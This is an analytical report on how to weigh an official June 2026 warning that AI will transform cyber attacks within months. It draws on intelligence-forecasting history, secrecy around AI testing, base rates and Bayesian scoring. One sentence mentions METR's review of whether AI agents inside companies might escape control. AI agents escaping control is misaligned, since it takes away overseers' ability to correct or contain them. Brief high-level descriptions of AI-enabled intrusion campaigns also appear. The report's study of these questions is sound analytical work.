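American analysts made the opposite error with Soviet long-range missiles. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass production. In a national estimate of August 1958, analysts judged that the country could have 100 missiles ready in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962. Politicians warned of a "missile gap". By September 1961, with photographs from the first spy satellites, the analysts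 had cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

The 1958 estimate was about what Soviet factories could make, and it may have been right about that. But the first missile was cumbersome, and Soviet leaders decided to wait for better ones. Readers wrongly took the estimate as a forecast of what the Soviet Union would do. Readers can easily make the same mistake with the claim that AI "could" transform cyber attacks.

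Such mistakes seem to have become less common, at least for nuclear weapons. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements in US national estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons. The early judgements were quite overconfident, and later ones were better. Those analysts had decades to learn about a technology that changed slowly, an advantage that analysts of AI don't have.

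Longer-range forecasts have sometimes scored surprisingly well. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology, including cyber and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about vehicles, weapons and protection averaged 0.65. One possible reason is that the cost and performance of computers had been improving steadily for decades, so forecasters could extend the trend.

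This is only partly a test of official forecasting. One source was an army study, but the others were a think-tank report, a scholar's book, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Kott and Perconti also scored generously, treating a statement that a technology might be possible with enough progress as a prediction that it would exist. They didn't count important technologies that nobody in the 1990s had predicted, although they call this a serious gap, since a country can lose a war to a weapon it didn't expect.

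The most important difference for the "months" claim is how Kott and Perconti treated timing. They counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if it had arrived fifteen years early. They contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which allowed a timing error of up to 30% of the forecast's length. By that standard, only 14% of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded, as did under 40% of those looking one to five years ahead.

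The same rule would allow a six-month forecast an error of less than two months either way. Fye and colleagues didn't study forecasts that short, so their success rates may not apply. But the comparison shows that it is much easier to predict what technology is coming than when it will arrive. The agencies predicted timing when they wrote "not years, it is months", though they avoided most of the risk of being wrong by not giving a number.

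### Kabul and Kyiv

Two recent official judgements about wars did have short deadlines, and both were badly wrong. Wars can change as fast as the June statement says AI will.

In June 2021, as the United States was withdrawing its troops from Afghanistan, American newspapers reported an intelligence assessment that the Afghan government could fall as soon as six months after the withdrawal. The Taliban then captured one provincial capital after another. On 11 August a US defence official, citing a new assessment, told Reuters that the Taliban could isolate Kabul within 30 days and perhaps take it within 90. They entered the city four days later.

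On paper, the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police, several times as many as the Taliban, and better equipment. The analysts misjudged how many would keep fighting once the Americans had left. Commanders who expected to lose made deals or went home, which gave other commanders more reason to do the same. A collapse of this kind can be slow for months and then finish in days. The analysts had seen the danger and kept predicting an earlier collapse, but the government fell sooner than they expected.

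Six months later they made the reverse mistake about Ukraine. American and British intelligence had correctly warned for months that Russia was preparing to invade, and had published their warnings in unusual detail. In early February 2022, according to press reports, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. By early April its forces had withdrawn from the area around Kyiv without taking the city.

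The forecast overestimated the Russian army, whose supply columns got stuck on the roads, and underestimated the city's defenders. In March, Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment.

The invasion itself was easier to foresee because satellites could photograph the troops, tanks and field hospitals along the border. Even so, France's intelligence services doubted that Russia would attack, because they thought it would lose too much by doing so. The photographs couldn't show what Vladimir Putin would decide or how Ukrainian soldiers would respond to an invasion.

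### Forecasting a technology that companies build

Intelligence analysts forecast best when they have followed a subject for years, are looking less than a year ahead, and the right answer is usually that things will stay as they are. They do worse when the outcome depends on something hidden, such as a secret weapons programme or an army's morale, and worst when each step of a change speeds up the next, as in the Afghan government's collapse.

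This pattern is hard to apply to AI. In politics, the safe forecast is that nothing much will happen in the next six months, but AI ability has been improving fast enough to change models a great deal in a year, and the safe forecast is that it will continue to do so. The American reports' tendency to predict too many events is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a warning about better models, though a better reason to doubt a warning that the improvement will set off something new, such as a wave of successful attacks on well-defended companies.

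Governments can also see more of this technology than the CIA could see of Stalin's bomb, because some companies let them test models before release. An official who has seen such a model and predicts that the public will be surprised within months is mainly predicting when the company will release it and to whom, since the model already exists.

That access is uneven, though, and probably doesn't extend to Chinese developers' unreleased models. It also doesn't reveal what a company will do next, or whether a government will step in, as the United States did in June. The missile gap showed that analysts can correctly judge what a country could build and still wrongly forecast what it will deploy.

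The effects are even harder to predict, because they depend on thousands of attackers and defenders. The Russian tanks at the border were good evidence of a threat but a poor guide to the result, and the same may be true of a model that can break into a company's network. Analysts greatly overestimated the defence in Kabul and greatly underestimated it in Kyiv. Even if agencies know exactly how good the next model is, they could misjudge the defenders again and be wrong in either direction about how AI will affect attack and defence.

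## Why outsiders find these claims hard to check

A company deciding how seriously to take the June statement can't see what the signatories saw, and it usually can't run the tests itself.

### A statement without sources

The agencies gave no source for their forecast, and CyberScoop pointed out that they did not specifically cite classified sources or methods. Outsiders can't tell from the statement whether the agencies had seen test results for unreleased models or had read the same public research as everyone else.

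Agencies have a good reason to hide some evidence, since describing what they know about a foreign programme can reveal how they found out. That doesn't explain why the signatories left out public evidence, such as the doubling times AISI had already published in May.

The best reply to this complaint is that CyberScoop found much of the agencies' reasoning matched what public experts had been saying for months. So readers can check a good deal of it without secret information, including the claims that AI helps attackers find flaws and that restricted abilities soon spread. But public experts are poorly placed to confirm the claim that models will exceed the industry's expectations, because their own expectations are among those the models are supposed to exceed.

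### Who can test the models

Governments test many models before release, but only because AI companies agree to it. In May 2026 the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Decoder reported that US intelligence agencies had early access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic employees work with the National Security Agency. David Imbordino, who signed the June statement, works at that agency, so he may well have known what these models could do.

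Outside researchers could not check for themselves that day because Anthropic had shut off both models after the export controls. Allied governments may also have to wait, since it was unclear in August whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" with early access to American models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The British government did not respond to Axios' questions.

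The American public also lost a source of test results at about the time of the warning. In June, White House officials told CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally, though its findings on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did become public.

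AISI's claims are easier for outsiders to check because it publishes its methods and the weaknesses of its tests. Outsiders can't repeat the Zero Energy runs, but they know that nobody was defending the network and that one router was misconfigured. They can also test an open-weight model of similar ability once one appears. At recent rates that takes about half a year, so a change forecast to come within "months" may already have happened by the time they can run the test.

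### The American testing framework

The June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine AI models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the meetings said the framework covered closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, left out open models, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

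Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the US government's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, said the pages revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The government reached an agreement with the nonprofit that month but then refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

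On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, answered for four agencies and withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber security information, confidential advice |
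| Draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Confidential advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners", 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

The government has a fair case for hiding the partners' names, which came from AI companies' confidential customer lists and could show attackers whom to target. It has a weaker case for hiding the definition of a covered model, which officials had already described to several companies. A public definition would have given outsiders at least one official account of what makes a model dangerous. The secrecy may also hurt the framework itself. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be joining.

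### What METR saw and could not publish

METR's study of Anthropic, which found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, is the best-documented case of missing evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, according to Zvi. The company had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the study therefore know roughly how much is missing, but readers of the June statement don't know whether anything was left out.

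Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But in a statement printed by ETV Bharat, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. If the missing pages explain what is speeding up the research, publishing them would make METR's work easier to check but could also help those companies. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure about it, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

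METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was arguably true, but readers could hardly have inferred from it that the figure was so close to two.

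METR said publicly that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Lowering Anthropic's August figure to correct for hype would have moved a reader further from the private estimate, although sceptics often assume that AI companies exaggerate how fast they are moving.

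Some outside reviews have less information redacted. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and apart from exceptions noted in the text, they redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions. That review covered whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control, which companies probably find easier to discuss than how they improve their models.

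KSL reported that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It still needs their cooperation for its next study. Zvi suggested that Congress could get around this by demanding the full report from Anthropic.

### One test that sounds like several

In the spring of 2026, a finance director could have read that ministers thought AI capabilities were doubling every four months, that a former head of the NCSC thought hacking abilities were speeding up, and that AI was beating earlier projections. All three claims came from AISI's tests, so they weren't independent confirmations, and any mistake in those tests would have affected all of them.

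The same problem affects the number of signatures on the June statement. Suppose a reader gives the forecast a 25% chance, which is odds of 1 to 3, and thinks each of the five countries would be twice as likely to endorse it if it were true. If each country had reached its view from separate evidence, the odds would become

(1/3) × 2⁵ = 32/3

or a probability of about 91%. If all five relied on a single shared assessment, their endorsement would count only once:

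(1/3) × 2 = 2/3

which is a probability of 40%.

The views of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies are probably only partly independent. The agencies describe their partnership as "deep and transparent" and stress how much threat information they share. But Canada and New Zealand had some access of their own to frontier models, and their officials could have objected if they had seen nothing to support the forecast.

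Official claims can also originate with companies. Congressman Garbarino said that the agencies' warning "underscores" what industry leaders had repeatedly told his committee. If the agencies had relied on the same companies, their warning was not independent confirmation. Similarly, when Axios reported officials' worries about Japanese models, its evidence of Japan's progress was Sakana AI's claim about its own product.

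METR's study had a similar effect in November. McCandlish said many of its conclusions matched his own, and the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward after reading it. A newspaper reader could have taken the independent evaluator, the company founder and the group of forecasters for three separate sources reporting rapid acceleration, but all three were relying mainly on data from inside one company.

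Intelligence services have made this mistake with terrible results. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations that four sources had described Iraq's mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The case rested mainly on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. An American agency had already labelled another of the four sources a fabricator.

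People who repeat a finding can still add evidence if they check it first. METR examined Anthropic's raw data and reached a blunter conclusion than the company had published, so its report is stronger evidence than a press release. A minister who quotes AISI shows that the government trusts AISI, but adds no new measurement.

### What an agency gains and loses by warning

An agency that misses a major threat can expect an inquiry, while one that warns too early may only be embarrassed. Let M be the cost to the agency of a missed threat and F the cost of a false alarm. If it cares only about its own costs, it will warn whenever the probability of the threat is above

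p = F / (F + M)

If an agency considers a missed threat nine times as bad as a false alarm, it will warn whenever it puts the probability of the threat above 10%. Readers can then infer from the warning only that the probability is above a threshold they don't know. They would learn far more if the agency called the threat "highly likely".

False alarms may lead people to ignore the next warning. In a 1978 article on intelligence failures, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that a more sensitive warning system reduces the risk of surprise but also produces more false alarms, which make people less responsive. In May 1973, for example, Israel partly mobilised its army for an attack that did not come. The head of its military intelligence had doubted the alarm, and the episode seemed to confirm his judgement. He also thought war unlikely that autumn, but Egypt and Syria attacked in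 October.

This effect has also been measured for tornado warnings. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Families who hear a siren can see within the hour whether a tornado came, but businesses that receive a forecast of "months" may never agree on whether it was a false alarm. A vague warning therefore damages the agency's credibility less.

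Warnings can also bring officials more power. The Hindustan Times reported that the June executive order was a victory for the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had wanted AI testing to put more weight on security. Some colleagues resented Cairncross's growing influence. But other White House advisers warned that heavy testing would hold back innovation, which the administration had made its priority. The two American signatories therefore had political reasons to play down the danger as well as to stress it. Outsiders who don't know which pressure was stronger would be wrong to assume that the signatories exaggerated.

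### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Historians can't be sure that Israel's alarm in May 1973 was false, because the mobilisation may have helped deter Egypt from attacking. Warnings about AI could be hard to judge for the same reason. If enough companies follow the agencies' advice, the number of serious breaches may stay low, and the warning will look mistaken even though it helped prevent them.

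The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the usual comparison. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures occurred when 2000 began. Some people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

The Y2K bug was a real flaw. Engineers found date errors when they tested systems beforehand, and some faults slipped through. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But some of the spending may have been unnecessary, because countries such as Italy and Russia, which prepared less, also had few serious failures. The comparison is imperfect, since those countries used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

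Counting attempted attacks separately from successful ones helps to distinguish a successful warning from a false alarm. Suppose attackers try 300 break-ins a month and 10% succeed, which makes 30 breaches. If attempts triple and defenders cut the success rate by two-thirds, there are still 30 breaches. Someone who counted only breaches would see no change, although the threat had grown and the defence had worked. If the warning had been a false alarm, attempts would not have risen much, and organisations that ignored the advice would be about as safe as before.

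Organisations that ignore advice also tend to be smaller and have fewer security staff than those that follow it, so they might suffer more breaches in any year. A fair comparison needs similar organisations that installed updates at different speeds, and an agency that counts incidents the same way before and after the warning. The NCSC may not have counted serious incidents consistently.

### What outsiders can check anyway

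Governments' actions can be better evidence of their beliefs than their statements, especially when acting has serious downsides. Ten days before the June statement, the US government forced one of the country's leading AI companies to withdraw its best models. The government's first known message clearing trusted partners for early access to a model is dated 25 June, three days after the statement. Officials apparently thought that even a few weeks' head start was worth arranging.

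This shows officials took the danger seriously, but they could still have been wrong. CyberScoop noted that older models could already do what had prompted the export controls. Officials also left open models out of the testing framework, which seems odd if they expected models with dangerous abilities to be free to download within months. They may have reasoned that new abilities appear in closed models first, or that Chinese developers would not volunteer for an American review.

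Deadlines and budgets are harder to interpret. An agency that expects its assumptions to go out of date within months should be installing its own updates faster and moving money before the next budget. The British government's main project for AI-based defence is a five-year programme. That could mean ministers expect slow change, or only that large public projects take years even when they are urgent.

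Irregular's laboratory tests and the FBI's work on real intrusions both suggested that AI intruders are still fairly easy to notice. Their agreement counts for more because they looked at different evidence, so a flaw in Irregular's tests could not have caused the FBI's finding.

Governments may eventually publish what the agencies knew. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies produced both a secret estimate and a public paper on Iraq's weapons. The government declassified the estimate's main judgements nine months later, after the invasion, and a Senate committee found in 2004 that the public paper had left out important caveats. Without political pressure like that over Iraq, American secrets can easily stay classified for 25 years, which would mean until 2051 for the June statement.

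Legislators don't have to wait that long. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees GCHQ, can examine secret material. British analysts must keep a fully referenced version of each formal assessment, so if any of them assessed the "months" forecast before Horne signed it, the committee could ask to see their work.

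## How to test a "months" claim

Outsiders can't inspect the evidence behind the June statement, but they can restate its forecast so that public evidence will eventually show whether it was right. This takes five steps: naming the predicted change, deciding how to measure it, finding out how often such changes have happened before, working out how far the warning should move an estimate based on that frequency, and scoring the result.

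### Name the stage

The agencies' "months" sentence could be about any of the four stages at which AI can change: ability, access, use or effect. Each reading needs its own forecast.

A company can choose which forecast to test based on the decision it faces. If it relies on developers keeping their best models away from criminals, it should test a forecast about access. A company deciding whether to replace an expensive control system needs a forecast about effects.

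Skipping this step makes it easy to count the wrong event as a success. In May 2026 Lee Klarich, the technology chief of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said organisations had a "narrow three-to-five-month window" before adversaries gained abilities like those of the newest models, according to *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*. The window would have closed between August and October, and attacks by AI agents rose sharply in October. But Klarich's prediction was about access to frontier abilities, and the October attackers mostly combined a free program with cheap Chinese models, so the rise in attacks doesn't show that he was right.

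### Fix a date, a threshold and a source

Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions is to tie them to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait, as Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)*. People have to write the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, before they know the outcome.

A good example to follow is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). The question covered critical infrastructure in G20 countries and had a deadline of 1 July 2026. An outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million would count as disruption, but espionage alone or a precautionary shutdown by defenders would not. The rule for establishing AI's part in an attack was weak, because it required only credible reporting that called the attack "AI-enabled", so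 the answer depends partly on journalists' choice of words.

Strict criteria can exclude events that seem to fit. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

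Betting markets on Anthropic's releases had a similar problem. In September the company began selling Fable 5.1, a Mythos-class model, to ordinary subscribers, but offered Mythos 5.1 by invitation only. According to Stokastic's *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026), a market on the next Mythos-class model paid out, while one on the public release of a model named Mythos stayed open. For a defender worried about what criminals can buy, the model's abilities matter, not its name.

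The choice of data source matters just as much, because someone who chooses it afterwards could report either a crisis or an ordinary month. Reuters asked 16 technology, insurance and security companies about October 2026, according to LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026). Most had seen attacks rise by 30% to 100% compared with a year earlier or with other months of 2026. The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. But Rapid7 saw 41% more attacks and no more critical incidents than before, while Sophos and Huntress handled about as many cases as a year earlier.

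These four sample forecasts apply the method to the June statement. All have the same deadline, 22 June 2027.

| Stage | Forecast | Who decides | What does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | A model working alone completes a simulated company network harder than The Last Ones in at least half of ten or more runs | AISI | Runs in which a person guides the model |
| Access | An open-weight model does at least as well as the April version of Mythos Preview on the same hacking tests | AISI, CAISI or Epoch AI | Developers' own scores; models available only by subscription |
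| Use | One group lets an AI agent choose the commands in attempted intrusions against at least 100 organisations within 30 days | A government agency or security company that describes AI's role | AI that only writes emails or code |
| Effect | Americans' and others' cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 reach $31 billion | The FBI's annual report | Estimates by anyone else |

Anyone writing these predictions in December 2026 already knows part of the outcome, so the predictions illustrate the method but don't demonstrate foresight. Their thresholds, however, come from figures available in June. The Chinese campaign of 2025 attacked about 30 organisations, and the threshold of 100 is roughly three times that. The $31 billion threshold is the median expert's forecast for 2026 in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey if AI progress is rapid, compared with $25 billion if it is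 slow.

The access forecast covers only models that anyone can download, because outsiders can't check what laboratories keep private. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China either already has Mythos-like abilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year. If China has them and doesn't disclose it, waiting for a deadline to pass won't show whether those assessments were right.

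The effect forecast is the least satisfactory because the FBI's total includes fraud that involves no hacking, and nearly half of 2026 had passed when the agencies issued their warning. A forecast for 2027 would cover only months after the warning, but the data would arrive after the deadline.

Small changes in a forecast's wording can reverse the answer. If the ability forecast required human defenders on the network, AISI's tests so far could not satisfy it. If the use forecast required proof that the attackers got inside 100 organisations, the answer would depend on which of CrowdStrike's counts for the October campaign was used, nine or about 140.

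A question is also more useful if its answer would change somebody's mind. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find 75 such questions. Before writing a forecast, a company can apply a simpler version by asking what it would do differently if the forecast came true.

### Find a base rate

A base rate is how often a change of a given size occurred in earlier periods of the same length. It gives the reader a starting estimate that does not depend on the warning.

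The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025, so reaching $31 billion would take a rise of about 48% in one year. Its earlier annual reports give these totals:

| Year | Reported losses | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.7 billion | |
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | 30% |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 20% |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
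| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | nearly $21 billion | about 26% |

Losses rose by at least 48% in two of these seven years, a base rate of 29%, but in none of the last three, a base rate of zero. Either period is a reasonable choice, because the recent years are more like 2026 and the full seven include the kind of sudden jump being forecast. Both big jumps came before ChatGPT was in wide use, so losses can rise this fast without AI contributing much.

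Three years without an event do not make it impossible. One standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

where k is the number of periods in which the event happened and n is the number of periods. The last three years then give 1/5, or 20%, and all seven give 3/9, or 33%.

The choice of period matters even more for rare disasters. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a paper from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, puts the damage from two 2017 worms at about $1 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya. Counting from 2017 to 2025 gives two such worms in nine years, or about one every four and a half years. But only one of those nine years had any, and a count starting in 2018 gives none. Both worms also used the same attack code leaked from the US National Security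 Agency, so they were hardly independent.

Whether a gain in ability is unusually fast depends on which of AISI's trends a reader uses. Fivefold growth in a year is normal if the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, but well above trend if it doubles every eight.

Attackers' use of AI was already growing quickly before the June statement. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports on Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share of their users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half-year to 56% in the next. IT-Online's *AI is driving more breaches, at an average cost of $6m* (2026) reports that IBM's yearly study found attackers had used AI in one in four malicious breaches, up 56% from about 16% the year before. IBM's figure includes deepfake impersonation, which needs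 no hacking skill. Still, a forecast that attackers would use AI more would have been nearly certain to come true, even without a new generation of models.

Base rates can also make a reader too calm. Microsoft found 1,130 vulnerabilities in its own products in 2025, or about 94 a month, and 1,411 in October 2026 alone, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Reasoning Models Expected to Significantly Escalate Cyber Threats* (2026). The October figure is about fifteen times the 2025 monthly average, an increase that a reader relying on the 2025 rate would have considered practically impossible.

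### What public forecasters expected

Public forecasting sites provide another starting point. On Metaculus, where volunteers give probabilities, one question was whether a major cyberattack would use a language model in an important way before 2025 (Metaculus, *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs*, 2023). A single death or $10 million of damage would have met the criteria, which are reproduced in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*. Another Metaculus question, dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), has a much higher threshold.

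| Event | Deadline | Latest or final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack using a language model | End of 2024 | 0.4%, 129 forecasters | No |
| Infrastructure disaster above $1 billion from an AI cyber attack | End of 2024 | 1%, 84 forecasters | No |
| State attack using AI disrupts G20 infrastructure | 1 July 2026 | 4%, 67 forecasters | No |
| Hacking ability like that of Mythos widely available | End of 2026 | 90% in June 2026 | Open |

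Final forecasts look more impressive than they are, because the outcome is nearly known as the deadline approaches. The RAND crowd put the chance of an attack before the deadline at 20% in mid-January 2026 and 15% about a month later, judging by RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. If an attack was equally likely every week, the passing of that month alone would have lowered the forecast from 20% to about 16%, so the forecasters had hardly changed their view of the danger.

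The open question comes from *Stephen Casper* (2026) on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. An AI wrote the question's criteria, which a model can meet whether customers rent it or download it. Fable 5.1 may therefore meet them, even though the sample forecast about open-weight models remains unsettled. The 90% does not indicate how soon criminals will have a similar model without safeguards.

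An even looser question was whether a "large-scale" cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part would happen by the end of 2025 (Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025)). The forecast stood at 19%, with only three forecasters. Whether the campaign that used Claude against 30 organisations counts depends on what "large-scale" means.

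### When nothing similar has happened before

Some possible attacks have never happened, so they have no base rate, and counting past cases gives zero for every period. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that does $100 billion of damage. It would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyber attack on a grid.

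Researchers can instead estimate the parts separately. Aguirre, Gershovich and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyber attacks that link AI's test scores to four quantities:

expected harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, lets each make 50% more attempts, and raises the chance of success from 10% to 12%. Expected harm is then 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6 times as high, if each success does the same damage as before. These numbers are invented, but real inputs come mostly from experts, who make their own estimates, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes.

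Errors also multiply. If the experts overestimate each of the three increases by half, the result is 3.4 times too high. Suitable experts are scarce too, because few people understand both AI development and the fields where it could do harm, as participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted. This kind of model is most useful for finding which part people disagree on.

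### Work out how far the warning should move the estimate

Bayes' rule combines the starting estimate with the new evidence:

P(change | warning) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the probability of the change before the warning, a is the chance that agencies would issue such a warning if the change was coming, and b is the chance that they would issue it if the change was not coming.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and thinks agencies would warn 90% of the time when a big change is coming and 45% of the time when it is not. The new probability is

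0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.45) ≈ 67%.

If agencies would warn 75% of the time even when no change is coming, the result is only about 55%. A warning is weak evidence when officials would probably have issued it anyway. Vague wording weakens a warning in this way because officials risk little by using it when they are unsure.

The starting estimate matters too. The lower two in this table are the FBI estimates from the last three years and from all seven.

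| Before the warning | After, if b is 45% | After, if b is 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 23% |
| 33% | 50% | 38% |
| 50% | 67% | 55% |

Using the longer run of years instead of the shorter one adds about 15 percentage points to the answer for the FBI forecast. Switching between the two assumptions about how freely agencies warn changes the answer by slightly less.

Nobody has published a count of official AI warnings that came to nothing, so b is a guess, and a reader should try several values. b probably also varies by stage. Officials who have tested an unreleased model are less likely to be wrong about its ability than about how much damage criminals will do with it. The same warning could therefore reasonably raise a reader's estimate for ability a lot while barely changing their estimate for effects.

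A reader whose 50% estimate already reflects AISI's test results should not count those results again through the agencies' warning. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams that link uncertain quantities that depend on each other, so that new data about one changes the estimates for the rest. AISI's tests can appear once in such a diagram, with lines to everything that relies on them.

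Some critics distrust this kind of arithmetic. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities carry no authority by themselves and can make vague fears look like measurements. They approve of numerical forecasting in general, and are writing about human extinction, where no one can check a forecast in time. Their objection still applies to a reader who makes up a and b and then quotes the result without saying they were guesses. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes people write their guesses down.

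### Score the forecast afterwards

The Brier score for one forecast is

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Take a forecast of 85%, the middle of the British range for "highly likely". If the event happens, the score is (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225. If it doesn't, the score is (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225, or 32 times as bad. The RAND crowd scored 0.0016 for its final 4%, and would have scored 0.04 for the 20% it gave in January.

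One result is weak evidence of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. One analyst says 85% and another correctly says 60%. If the event happens, the overconfident analyst's squared error is 0.0225 and the accurate analyst's is 0.16, so the overconfident analyst gets the better score six times out of ten. Over many such events, the accurate analyst has the lower average error, 0.24 against about 0.30.

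Around twenty independent forecasts would begin to separate them. If an analyst gives each event an 85% chance and 17 of the 20 happen, the true rate is unlikely to be 60%, because at that rate 17 or more would happen only about 2% of the time. The four sample forecasts are too few, and they aren't independent, because a much better open-weight model could make several come true at once.

AI may make it easier to collect enough forecasts. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about real events and work out the answers several months later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions. About a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as whether breaches would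 fall if companies followed a warning, and no one has yet measured how much they have improved.

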